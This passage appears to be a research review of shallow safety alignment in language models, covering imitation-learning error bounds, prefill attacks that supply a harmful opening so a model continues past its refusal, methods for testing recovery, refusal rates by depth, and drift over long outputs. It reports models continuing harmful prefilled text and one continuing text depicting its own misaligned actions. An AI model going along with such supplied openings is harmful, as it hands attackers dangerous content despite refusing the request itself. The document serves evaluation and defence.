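Kao and colleagues also fine-tuned three models of up to about 2 billion parameters on examples with refusals at different points in the response. Gemma's average safety score was 0.42 after training with refusals at the start, 0.46 with refusals at random depths, and 0.61 with the phrases of the response rotated through different orders. These results favour varied training examples, but the scores came from a 1-billion-parameter model, and the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

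### When length need not matter

All the calculations so far take the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask how the final error depends on the number of demonstrations, and find that it need not grow with length at all. They study imitation with the log loss, which is the loss in supervised fine-tuning. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

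8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R the largest total reward for a response, and |Π| the number of candidate models among which training chooses. T does not appear, but the result depends on several conditions:

- One of the candidates matches the expert exactly.
- The demonstrations are independent samples of the expert's complete responses, and training finds the candidate with the lowest loss on them.
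- R stays fixed as responses get longer, as it does when a response is simply right or wrong. If every token can earn a reward of up to one, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to length.
- The log of |Π| does not grow with length. This is plausible for a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position, but not for a system with separate parameters for each step.

People and language models can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the case where the expert acts partly at random is more relevant here. The bound then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, roughly as R√(log|Π| / n). It still doesn't depend on length if R is fixed, but if every token earns a reward, R can grow with T, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

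The proof for the first kind of expert compares whole responses. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one generates the response. Training on the expert's states therefore also limits how often the learner departs from the expert on states the learner reaches itself. The loss from any departure is at most R, however many tokens follow. The quadratic bound is still correct, but it starts from an average error per step and assumes the worst-case distribution of those errors.

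Foster and colleagues obtain their guarantee by making departures rare, without requiring the learner to recover from them. A model could meet every condition of the theorem and still continue each of its rare mistakes to the end of the response, so the theorem doesn't help us judge whether a model can recover.

The bound also can't certify a particular language model. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, log|Π| is about 11 billion, so the bound would need tens of billions of demonstrations to rule anything out. It is useful for showing how the error scales with length.

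In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in their one language task, in which a transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and the size of the expert network's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, did rise with length. That explanation is consistent with the theorem, but long documents and proofs may also be harder to write than short ones, so a developer shouldn't assume the fourth condition holds.

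### Students that cannot match the teacher

The first condition fails when a small model learns from a much larger one and cannot reproduce its behaviour exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case, known as misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure how far apart two models' distributions over complete responses are with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the distributions are identical. They compare the model that training selects with the best model available.

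With the log loss, the selected model can be worse than the best candidate by a factor that grows in proportion to response length. If the best candidate is at a distance of 0.0001 from the teacher, training on responses of 1,000 tokens might select one at a distance of around 0.1, ignoring constant factors. More data doesn't remove the problem, because the wrong candidate still has the lower loss.

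Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no objective that adds up separate losses for each token can avoid this growth in general. Such objectives include most of the weighting schemes a developer might try. The result has limited practical force because the proof uses separate parameters for each position and a case in which the best candidate's error is only 2⁻ᵀ. Comparing the probabilities of whole responses keeps the factor constant, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant for a simplified class of language models.

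Demonstrations that contain mistakes cause a different problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert that acts as intended with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to noise. The learner tries to match the expert without the noise. When it learns from fixed demonstrations of T steps, its error bound contains the factor (1 − η)^−(T+2), and the paper proves that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. For 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 2.7 if η is 0.1%, but about 24,000 if η is 1%. One explanation is that if a single error takes a demonstration off course, very few demonstrations show what the expert would do late in an error-free response.

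When the expert instead gives feedback on the learner's own states, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with length. Sriraman and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7. Their noisy teacher made an error with probability 0.2 at each token and produced only random tokens after its first error. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation learned nothing. A variant in which the student always wrote its most likely next token reached perfect accuracy, probably because such responses stayed on correct paths, where the teacher was still usually right.

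Training on the student's own responses therefore helped even though the teacher could not demonstrate recovery. If on-policy training improves long responses, a developer can't conclude that the model has learned to correct itself, since it may only have learned to make errors less often.

### What a front-loaded loss guarantees

Suppose a loss weights the token t places after the first by 0.98ᵗ, as D2PO does, and training reduces the weighted sum of errors to L. No position can contribute more than L to the sum, so the error at position t is at most L / 0.98ᵗ. This limit is about 57 times looser at t = 200 than at the first token, so with L = 0.01 it rises from 1% to 57%. From t = 228 on, it exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the error. An objective that cuts off the end of each response gives no limit on errors after the cut.

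This calculation treats the loss as an error rate, whereas D2PO compares pairs of responses. It also allows all the error to be at one position, and ignores the starting model's abilities and the effect of shared weights. The distillation experiments showed that later predictions can improve even when their weight in the loss is zero. So the factor of 57 describes how much weaker the guarantee becomes, and the actual error at token 200 may be no higher than at the start.

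The same theory gives some support for favouring early tokens, but much less than 0.98ᵗ implies. If the model never recovers, a mistake at position t can spoil the T − t tokens after it, so the natural weight is proportional to T − t. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that weight is still 80% of its initial value after 200 tokens. If the model usually recovers within 20 tokens, a mistake does about the same damage almost anywhere, so the natural weights are nearly equal. A decay of 0.98ᵗ is far steeper than either, so it needs another justification, such as less reliable feedback at late positions or savings in computation.

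Limited data could be another reason. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) analyses agents that learn only from the first H steps of each demonstration. A longer H covers more of the task, but it means choosing among more distinct behaviours during training. The paper derives conditions under which a shorter or intermediate H gives a tighter error bound than the full length, and the best H changes with the amount of expert data. These bounds apply to error on histories the teacher produced, so they don't cover what the agent does after its own mistakes.

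### Prefixes outside the average

Every guarantee in this area can fail when the opening of a response is supplied to the model, because the model may almost never write that opening itself. If a model's failure rate over its own responses is e, and it writes a certain opening with probability q, then its failure rate after that opening can be as high as e / q, up to a maximum of 100%. If e and q are both 0.001, the model could fail every time after the opening. A particular 20-token opening might have a probability of one in a trillion, and then even an average failure rate of one in a billion would not limit the failure rate after that opening.

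The guarantee for DAgger has this gap too. DAgger worked for *Super Mario Bros.* because the learner kept getting stuck during training, whereas an aligned model rarely writes a harmful opening. Training on expert demonstrations is no better. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that, for robot control, fitting the expert's states guarantees good performance only near the expert's trajectories.

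A recovery rate estimated from a model's own slips may be too high for a fluent harmful paragraph that someone else wrote, since the model's own slips may be much easier to correct.

The bounds become usable again if a developer treats the prompt and the supplied opening together as the starting state. The developer then has to estimate the error rate e from continuations of a chosen set of openings, and T counts only the tokens after the opening. The result covers openings that resemble that set, so the developer has to decide which kinds and lengths of opening to include.

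## Testing recovery from a supplied opening

The most direct test of recovery is to supply the start of a faulty response and score what the model writes next. An evaluator runs this prefill test in four steps:

1. Choose requests that the model normally refuses and find a harmful response to each.
2. Keep the first d tokens of each response, for several values of d, including zero.
3. Let the model continue from each cut, several times if it samples at random.
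4. Score the new text and calculate, for each d, the share of continuations that return to the intended behaviour.

At d = 0 this share is the model's ordinary success rate. How quickly it falls as d grows shows how far into a response the model can still recover. Choices made at each step can change the result.

### Choosing the openings

Well-aligned models rarely write long harmful answers, so researchers usually take the openings from another model. *Any-Depth Alignment* fine-tuned a GPT model to be harmful and took the openings from its answers. This model complied with every request in four sets of harmful requests, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

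The tested model might never write an opening like the supplied one. Recovering from it may be harder than recovering from the model's own slips, or easier because the style is unfamiliar. Researchers could instead collect the tested model's own harmful openings. If it writes one in every thousand responses, collecting 300 openings requires about 300,000 responses, which is practical for a small model. To use less compute, they could have the base model write the openings and then report how probable those openings are under the tested model.

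Models can also sometimes tell that someone else wrote a supplied opening. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this with 1,527 harmless either-or preference questions, so that safety training would not affect the answers. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept the questions it always answered the same way. They then supplied text arguing for the opposite answer, let the model continue, and checked whether it returned to its usual choice. They also asked the model, in a separate follow-up question, whether anyone had inserted part of its earlier output.

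Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the passages inserted into its responses, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the insertion was part of its reasoning, the model returned to its usual choice in 48.6% of cases. Recognition and recovery often occurred separately. When the insertion began the answer, the model recognised it but still went along with it in 28% of cases, and returned to its usual choice without recognising it in 12%. An unfamiliar style mainly affected recognition, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected recovery.

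This suggests that an unfamiliar style may distort a recovery test less than one might expect, at least on harmless questions. Distortion is probably a greater risk in tests of agents. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an agent had already taken seriously misaligned actions, and Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of them. If a model behaves better because it recognises a transcript as someone else's, its developers will overestimate how well it would behave after drifting on its own.

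The 88% figure has no control, because the researchers had no comparable transcripts written by Opus 4.5 itself. A control matters because on coding tasks the newer Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. The researchers also found that their software had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and that Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue. Evaluators should therefore check the raw text the model receives.

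### Where to cut and how long to continue

The number of tokens is only a rough measure of depth. The first 100 tokens are less than 3% of a 3,500-token answer but a third of a 300-token one, and they may contain nothing but an introduction. A longer opening may already include the dangerous details. The response is then past its harm horizon, and no continuation can make it harmless as a whole. Testing whether the model stops there is still useful, but the evaluator has to score the new text separately, because a judge that reads both together may count the supplied text against the model.

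Where the supplied text ends probably matters too. A model that receives half a sentence may finish it before changing course, so the evaluator should include some cuts at the ends of sentences. With a reasoning model, the evaluator must also choose whether to put the supplied text in the reasoning or in the answer. If it goes in the answer, the model may have no chance to reason about the request first.

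The continuation also has to be long enough for the model to recover. If a model starts a refusal with probability 0.01 at each token, it will do so within 50 tokens in about 39% of cases and within 500 in about 99%. A 50-token window would make this model look much worse at recovering than it is. But a refusal after 400 more tokens of harmful instructions is less useful than one after ten, so the evaluator should let the response finish and record where the refusal began.

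### Scoring harm instead of refusal phrases

Searching a continuation for refusal phrases, as Lyu and colleagues did, takes the least compute of any scoring method. The table compares such a search over the next 50 tokens with a judge that reads the whole continuation and rates how harmful it is.

| What the model does next | Phrase search | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses and stops | Recovered | Recovered |
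| Gives safe advice without refusing | Failed | Recovered |
| Wanders off topic | Failed | Not harmful, but not the intended behaviour either |
| Refuses, then resumes the harmful answer | Recovered | Failed |
| Continues for 200 tokens, then refuses | Failed | Depends on what those tokens contain |

A refusal rate of 10% therefore doesn't imply an attack success rate of 90%. Harm judges have thresholds too, and the one Qi and colleagues used could count a partly harmful continuation as safe. The best approach is to report both measures and read a sample of the cases where they differ.

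### Controls

A model that abandoned every supplied opening would get a perfect score on this test but would be useless. The evaluator should therefore also supply openings from harmless answers to harmless requests, cut at the same depths, and count how often the model abandons them. Some of these requests should sound dangerous, since a model that reacts to alarming words will probably fail on those first.

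The test should also have the base model continue the same harmful openings. If the base model recovers as often as the aligned model, alignment training did not improve recovery. For a developer evaluating two training objectives, the most useful comparison is between two models that start from the same base model and differ only in the objective.

Small test sets also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a model recovers in half of 330 cases, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points, and with 100 cases it is about ten. Sampling several continuations per opening gives a better estimate for those openings but doesn't make them more representative.

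### Refusal rates by depth

Qi and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat and an aligned Gemma-7B, using the HEx-PHI requests. With no supplied text, the models gave harmful answers in 0% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. As the supplied opening grew longer, the rates rose quickly to over 50%. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, so this result doesn't depend on detecting refusal phrases.

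*Any-Depth Alignment* extended the test to openings of up to 2,500 tokens, using AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. It counted a model as refusing if any of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. On AdvBench, 25 supplied tokens lowered most models' refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including those of gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens.

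Training on recovery examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, helped considerably but not at every depth. The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B after 500 supplied tokens.

| Test set | Original aligned model | After training on recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

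With a supplied opening of 100 tokens, the retrained model refused about 90% of the time. An evaluator who tested only that length would have concluded that recovery was almost solved. But another 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions lowered the refusal rate to about 10%, so evaluators should run the test after all other training is complete.

On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the retrained Gemma refused 12.8% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the original. The retraining therefore did not simply make it refuse more often in general. But the model answered those requests without a supplied opening, so it might still abandon harmless text that someone else had started.

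The phrase search and the 50-token window probably make these refusal rates somewhat too low, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to almost zero, because the same scoring found refusals about half the time in the retrained Gemma. The bigger limitation is that the newest models in these two studies date from 2025, and most are older.

### How early the outcome is settled

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-1.5B to find the point at which a supplied opening takes effect. The model refused all 100 harmful requests when it wrote its own opening, but only 3% when it was given a short affirmative one. Its activations at the end of each request still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but this distinction no longer led to refusal.

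Kwon then added the activation direction that marks harm back at chosen positions in the response. Adding it over the first half restored refusals in 42% of cases, about the same as the 41% from adding it over the whole response. Adding it over the second half restored refusals in only 6% of cases, even at double strength. Part of the effect was general disruption, since in a related run random directions of the same size restored refusals in 14% of cases on average, compared with 48% for the harm direction.

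The "response" in this experiment was only the supplied words and the next 18 tokens, so its first half ended about seven tokens after the supplied words. Adding the direction only to tokens the model had generated restored at most 3%, so the correction had to include the supplied words. This fits the other evidence that the first few tokens largely determine whether these models refuse. But the experiment used one small model, identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases, and didn't test what happens hundreds of tokens into a response. Kwon also changed activations, not weights, so the weak effect in the second half doesn't imply that training couldn't teach a model to recover there.

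### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic has tested its models for prefill susceptibility since at least May 2025, when it assessed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 also more readily continued text in which it had supposedly taken misaligned actions on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute found the same in separate tests. Anthropic did not consider the behaviour entirely new or actively dangerous.

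These findings come partly from an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model tries to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10. One score covers concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted harmful turns in the tested model's voice. On this score, Mythos 5 was about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports a minor regression in prefill susceptibility from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 lists neither an improvement nor a regression on prefills among its key alignment findings.

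Newer and more capable models have not steadily become better at resisting supplied text. The size of the problem is harder to determine because the scores are averages of a judge's ratings and don't measure how often models recover. Anthropic notes that the scores depend on the chosen scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models.

The audit score also does not measure recovery within a response. It uses full-turn prefills, in which the inserted turn is complete and the model begins a new one, so even a shallowly aligned model can refuse. A partial-turn prefill stops in the middle of a response and makes the model continue from there, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues and in *Any-Depth Alignment*. A model could score well on full-turn prefills and still fail to recover from a partial one.

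### Which providers accept prefills

Anthropic says that partial-turn prefills are not generally available to external users starting with Claude Opus 4.6. The restriction also applies when another company hosts the model. A developer posting as cormierjohn reported in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* that the data company Databricks' service for Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error whenever a conversation ended with a model turn.

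Anthropic announces the restriction in a footnote without giving a reason. It describes partial-turn prefill there as "more powerful" than the full-turn version, so preventing misuse is a plausible motive.

Customers can still send invented earlier turns, because they supply the conversation history with each request. Anthropic has begun to limit this too. For affected accounts, its API returns an error if a customer has changed any message before a block of the model's reasoning. Customers can avoid the error by leaving that reasoning out, but then the model doesn't see it.

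Other providers still allow partial-turn prefills. For their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported them on OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies.

Blocking prefills stops a simple form of misuse, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model is no better at recovering if random sampling leads it to the same text. The restriction also prevents outside researchers without special access from measuring how well the newest Claude models recover within a response.

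### Whether the test is fair

One could object that a model that continues a harmful opening is only doing what the tester asked. Anthropic once told developers that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve performance. On this view, a failed test shows that the model follows the format well, not that its alignment is shallow.

Kwon found some evidence for this view by stopping the first few generated tokens from attending to the supplied opening. In a base model with no safety training, this lowered the rate of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the input left it at 64%. Much of an opening's influence therefore seems to come from a language model's normal tendency to continue the text before it, so prefills can work without switching off a special safety mechanism.

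This explanation does not excuse the failure, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests even when a user explicitly asks them to comply, and a supplied opening is another way of asking. The failure is also not due to missing information. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Gemma-2-9B almost never refused after 500 tokens of harmful text, but when researchers asked it whether its previous response was harmful, it flagged the text in 95% to 99% of cases.

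An evaluator can check how much of a failure comes from deference to the supplied text by repeating the test with an instruction that the text may contain mistakes and that the model is free to correct them. A large improvement would suggest that the model can recover but treats the prefill as an order. If the instruction makes little difference, deference is a less likely explanation. The evaluator can also compare recovery from harmful answers with recovery on harmless preferences, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A model that gives up a mild preference after a supplied opening but still turns back from a harmful answer has probably learned something specific about harm.

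The objection is stronger against using the test to predict how often a model will go wrong by itself. The test measures the chance of recovery after a particular opening, and that measurement is correct whoever wrote the opening. For an open-weight model, the chance of failing to recover is also close to the success rate that an attacker with the same openings could expect. If a provider blocks prefills, the remaining risk within a response comes from text the model writes itself. To estimate that risk, the evaluator must weight each opening by how often the model would produce it.

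## Testing long generations for drift the model causes itself

A model can also make a mistake in a long response or conversation without being given a faulty opening. That mistake then becomes part of the prefix. To test whether such mistakes lead to more, an evaluator has to let the model write at length and then work out why the later output is worse. There are at least three possible reasons.

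### Why long outputs get worse

The simplest reason longer tasks fail more often is that errors add up. Even if the model is as accurate at step 100 as at step 1, a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake. A mistake in the prefix may also make another more likely. Or the task may get harder with length regardless of earlier mistakes, because the model has more text to keep track of or because the last steps of a proof are harder than the first.

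All three lower the success rate on whole tasks, so an evaluator can't use it to tell them apart. The evaluator needs the error rate at each step, counting a step as correct if it follows properly from the previous one, even if the previous one was wrong. If this rate stays flat, errors are only adding up. If it rises, either of the other two explanations could be right.

Comparing runs that contain an early mistake with runs that don't is misleading, because the runs with a mistake are more likely to be on hard problems. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, with a 1% error rate at every step, and half are hard, with a 10% rate, and that no error ever causes another. The error rate at step 2 is then 9.2% after a mistake at step 1 and 5.3% after a correct first step, even though the mistake had no effect on step 2.

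### The same position with three histories

A controlled comparison avoids this by fixing the position and changing only what comes before it. The evaluator picks a late step and has the model carry it out after a clean history, after a history the model wrote itself, and after a history with errors inserted at random places. The table gives the expected error rate at the late step, compared with the first step.

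| Cause | Clean history | Own history | Deliberately faulty history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only add up | Same | Same | Same |
| Errors breed errors | Same | Higher | Higher, and rising with the number of errors |
| Length makes the task harder | Higher | Higher by the same amount | Higher by the same amount |

Length and the model's own text usually both contribute to the rise in errors. For example, a model's error rate might be 1% at the first step and, by step 100, 4% after a clean history and 10% after its own. About three points of the increase then come from length and six from something in the model's own text. Running the model on the deliberately faulty history tests whether its mistakes cause those six points.

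Errors inserted on purpose may be unlike the ones the model makes, and a clean history from another author may differ from the model's text in style as well as accuracy. Starting from the model's own text and editing as little as possible is probably safest. Open-ended prose has no single correct history to restore, which made early experiments on exposure bias hard to design.

### Exposure bias in older models

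He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used real text as the clean history in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, which they later revised and published as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia, gave it the first 20 tokens of an article followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens, and had it write 20 more. The prefix was either the article's real continuation or one the model had written.

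If exposure bias makes errors compound, the new text should be better after a real prefix than after one the model wrote, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. Neither happened. One quality measure was BLEU, which counts short phrases shared with real text. The score after a real prefix, divided by the score after the model's own, was 0.998 for prefixes of 20 tokens and 1.003 for prefixes of 100. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the new text an average of 3.61 after real prefixes of 60 tokens and 3.59 after the model's own.

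The model did react to badly damaged text. Shuffling the words of a real prefix made the ratio rise from 1.06 at 20 tokens to 1.10 at 60, and replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered quality by about 10%. But when the model continued from a shuffled prefix, its text improved as it got further from the prefix. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

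The model recovered the ability to write passable Wikipedia prose. The BLEU score doesn't measure whether the new tokens agree with the earlier ones, and He and colleagues point out that a model that ignored its context would pass the test. A model could invent a date at token 40 and rely on it at token 90 without lowering its score. The raters also scored how well the new text fitted its context, and the gap on that score was about 3%, though part of it is because the model's own prefixes were harder to continue sensibly.

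*Why Exposure Bias Matters* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, using the smallest GPT-2. Arora and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it write up to a total length of 512. As a stand-in for the true author they used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, and they measured the model's error at each token as its divergence from this stand-in. If ε is the average error per token on real text and R is the total error over l tokens of the model's own text, the excess error is

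(R − lε) / (lε).

The excess error is zero if errors only add up. In the experiment it was 39% with ordinary sampling, 25% with more random sampling, 61% when the program always picked the most likely token, and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length.

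The paper describes the growth as near-quadratic, which fits its shape, but the excess is small. An excess of 39% over about 500 tokens makes the total 1.4 times what linear growth would give, while the worst-case bound from imitation learning allows about 500 times. The weights were also the same in every condition. Much of the difference came from the method of choosing tokens, and always choosing the most likely one often made GPT-2 repeat a sentence over and over.

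The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. The closest equivalent in He and colleagues' work is a next-word divergence, which was only 1 to 3% higher on the model's own prefixes, but those prefixes were short. Their measure was also bounded, whereas the measure in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which GPT-2 gave almost no probability could make up much of the total. The stand-in author had also trained on real articles, so its own predictions may be wrong after strange machine-written text. I would conclude only that sampled text drifted little over 100 tokens and noticeably more over 500.

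Both teams tested models trained with the ordinary next-token loss, which weights every position equally. Whatever drift they found therefore arose without front-loaded training.

### Loops in long mathematics answers

Modern models rarely repeat a sentence forever, but damage to the weights can bring the problem back. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantized several small models, compressing them to under three bits per weight to save memory, and then trained each one to match an uncompressed teacher on fixed texts. Averaged over six cases, the models kept 86% of their original performance on short questions that required no generation. They kept 56% on grade-school mathematics (answers of about 130 tokens), 27% on harder problems (about 410 tokens) and 16% on competition problems (about 3,200 tokens).

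Harder problems also have longer answers here, so these figures alone don't show that errors led to more errors. The outputs are more informative. On 200 of the harder problems, 70% of the answers from a compressed Qwen3-0.6B ended in a repeated phrase, compared with 12% for the original model. The compressed model ran out of tokens before finishing 95% of its answers, compared with 27% for the original. The two models finished their answers at similar rates for the first few dozen tokens, and the rates differed only later.

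Chen and colleagues then trained the compressed model on its own responses. The share ending in a loop fell to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. This stage also added rewards for correct answers and, for this model, used a larger teacher, so the prefixes weren't the only change. But the same number of further training steps on fixed texts helped much less, which is fairly good evidence that unfamiliar prefixes caused much of the problem. It isn't evidence about front-loading, because the loss on the fixed texts covered every position.

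### Past mistakes that cause new ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the full comparison on a task simple enough that an error-free history can be computed exactly. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. Later turns are harder only because the conversation is longer.

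Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the failures were not only due to having more turns in which to make a mistake.

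To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that had a chosen error rate. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The two effects responded differently to model size. Non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. One explanation Sinha and colleagues offer is that a language model continues the pattern in its context, so the same tendency that helps it follow good examples also makes it more likely to err after its own mistakes.

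Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes but don't decide between them. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or the software's removal of earlier reasoning from the conversation may have made each turn more independent. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers, which looks more like ignoring a faulty history than repairing it. This works only if the information needed for a fresh start is still in the context.

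Telling models to check their work was less effective. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first but used up their context sooner and then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

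*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research: models had difficulty correcting their own errors without outside feedback, but could often fix an error once it had been located. So for accuracy, finding an error may be harder than fixing it. The difficulty seems to be different with harmful text, since Gemma-2-9B identified its answers as harmful when asked but continued them anyway.

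Long reasoning doesn't have to drift. In a separate test of adding many numbers within one turn, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If it corrected none of its errors, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. Models that answered without reasoning could not handle more than six numbers.

Results for agents are less certain. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of these failures resembled self-conditioning, for example because an agent kept repeating a search that had already failed. But nobody reran the agents with a clean history to test whether earlier mistakes caused the later ones. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it can't come up with a better one.

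Front-loaded training probably does not cause the self-conditioning in the running-total task. Each answer is only a few tokens long and begins a new turn, so the mistakes occur at the earliest positions of a response, where a front-loaded objective puts most of its signal.

### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In ordinary conversations, the model's early mistakes often come from guessing what the user wants. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding and mathematics into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When a single message contained all the pieces, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

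Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score near the top of each set of ten fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended much more on chance. The researchers also found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that solution after the user had supplied the missing facts.

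A further experiment separates some of the causes. The table gives GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks.

| What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

In the first and last rows, the final message contains everything the model needs. The 14-point difference between them must come from the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own premature answers. The other 17 or so points of loss disappear when the user repeats the facts, so they reflect the difficulty of collecting scattered information. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) emphasizes this second source of loss. It attributes the losses to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and reports that rewriting ambiguous messages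 as explicit instructions reduces them substantially.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed or summarized a model's earlier replies to test how they affected later ones. On mathematics problems split in the same way, accuracy partly recovered when the model saw the user's messages but not its own answers. In real conversations, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often led to answers at least as good as those with the full history.

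Huang and colleagues also looked for faults that carry over from one reply to the next, such as an invented fact or code for the wrong method. A judge model found them in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. When the researchers reran 96 of these cases with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, none of the faults came back.

This rules out length as the main cause, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A fault can't carry over from a reply that has been removed, so the result was nearly certain in advance. Some of the faults might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the same history. GPT-5.2 also had not written the earlier replies, which came from logged conversations. A better control would correct the fault in the earlier reply and leave everything else unchanged.

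The two reasoning models tested by Laban and colleagues, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. This need not contradict the results of Sinha and colleagues, because a wrong total is easy to ignore when all the numbers are still available, while an assumption in an earlier reply can look like part of the user's request. The reasoning models also wrote replies about a third longer, which gave them more opportunities to make assumptions.

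Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

These experiments compare finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they can't show that a training objective is the cause. Each reply also begins a new turn, where even shallow alignment should be at full strength, yet these models often stuck with their earlier mistakes.

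### Drift in behaviour instead of accuracy

All the measurements so far concern accuracy or text quality, which may decline while a model still refuses harmful requests, or stay high while it deceives its user. Sinha and colleagues suggest a possible link between accuracy and alignment by comparing self-conditioning to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. They cite studies in which larger models changed more in personality over long conversations. If models continue the character that their past behaviour implies, breaking one rule could make them more likely to break another. Results on addition can't confirm this hypothesis about aligned behaviour.

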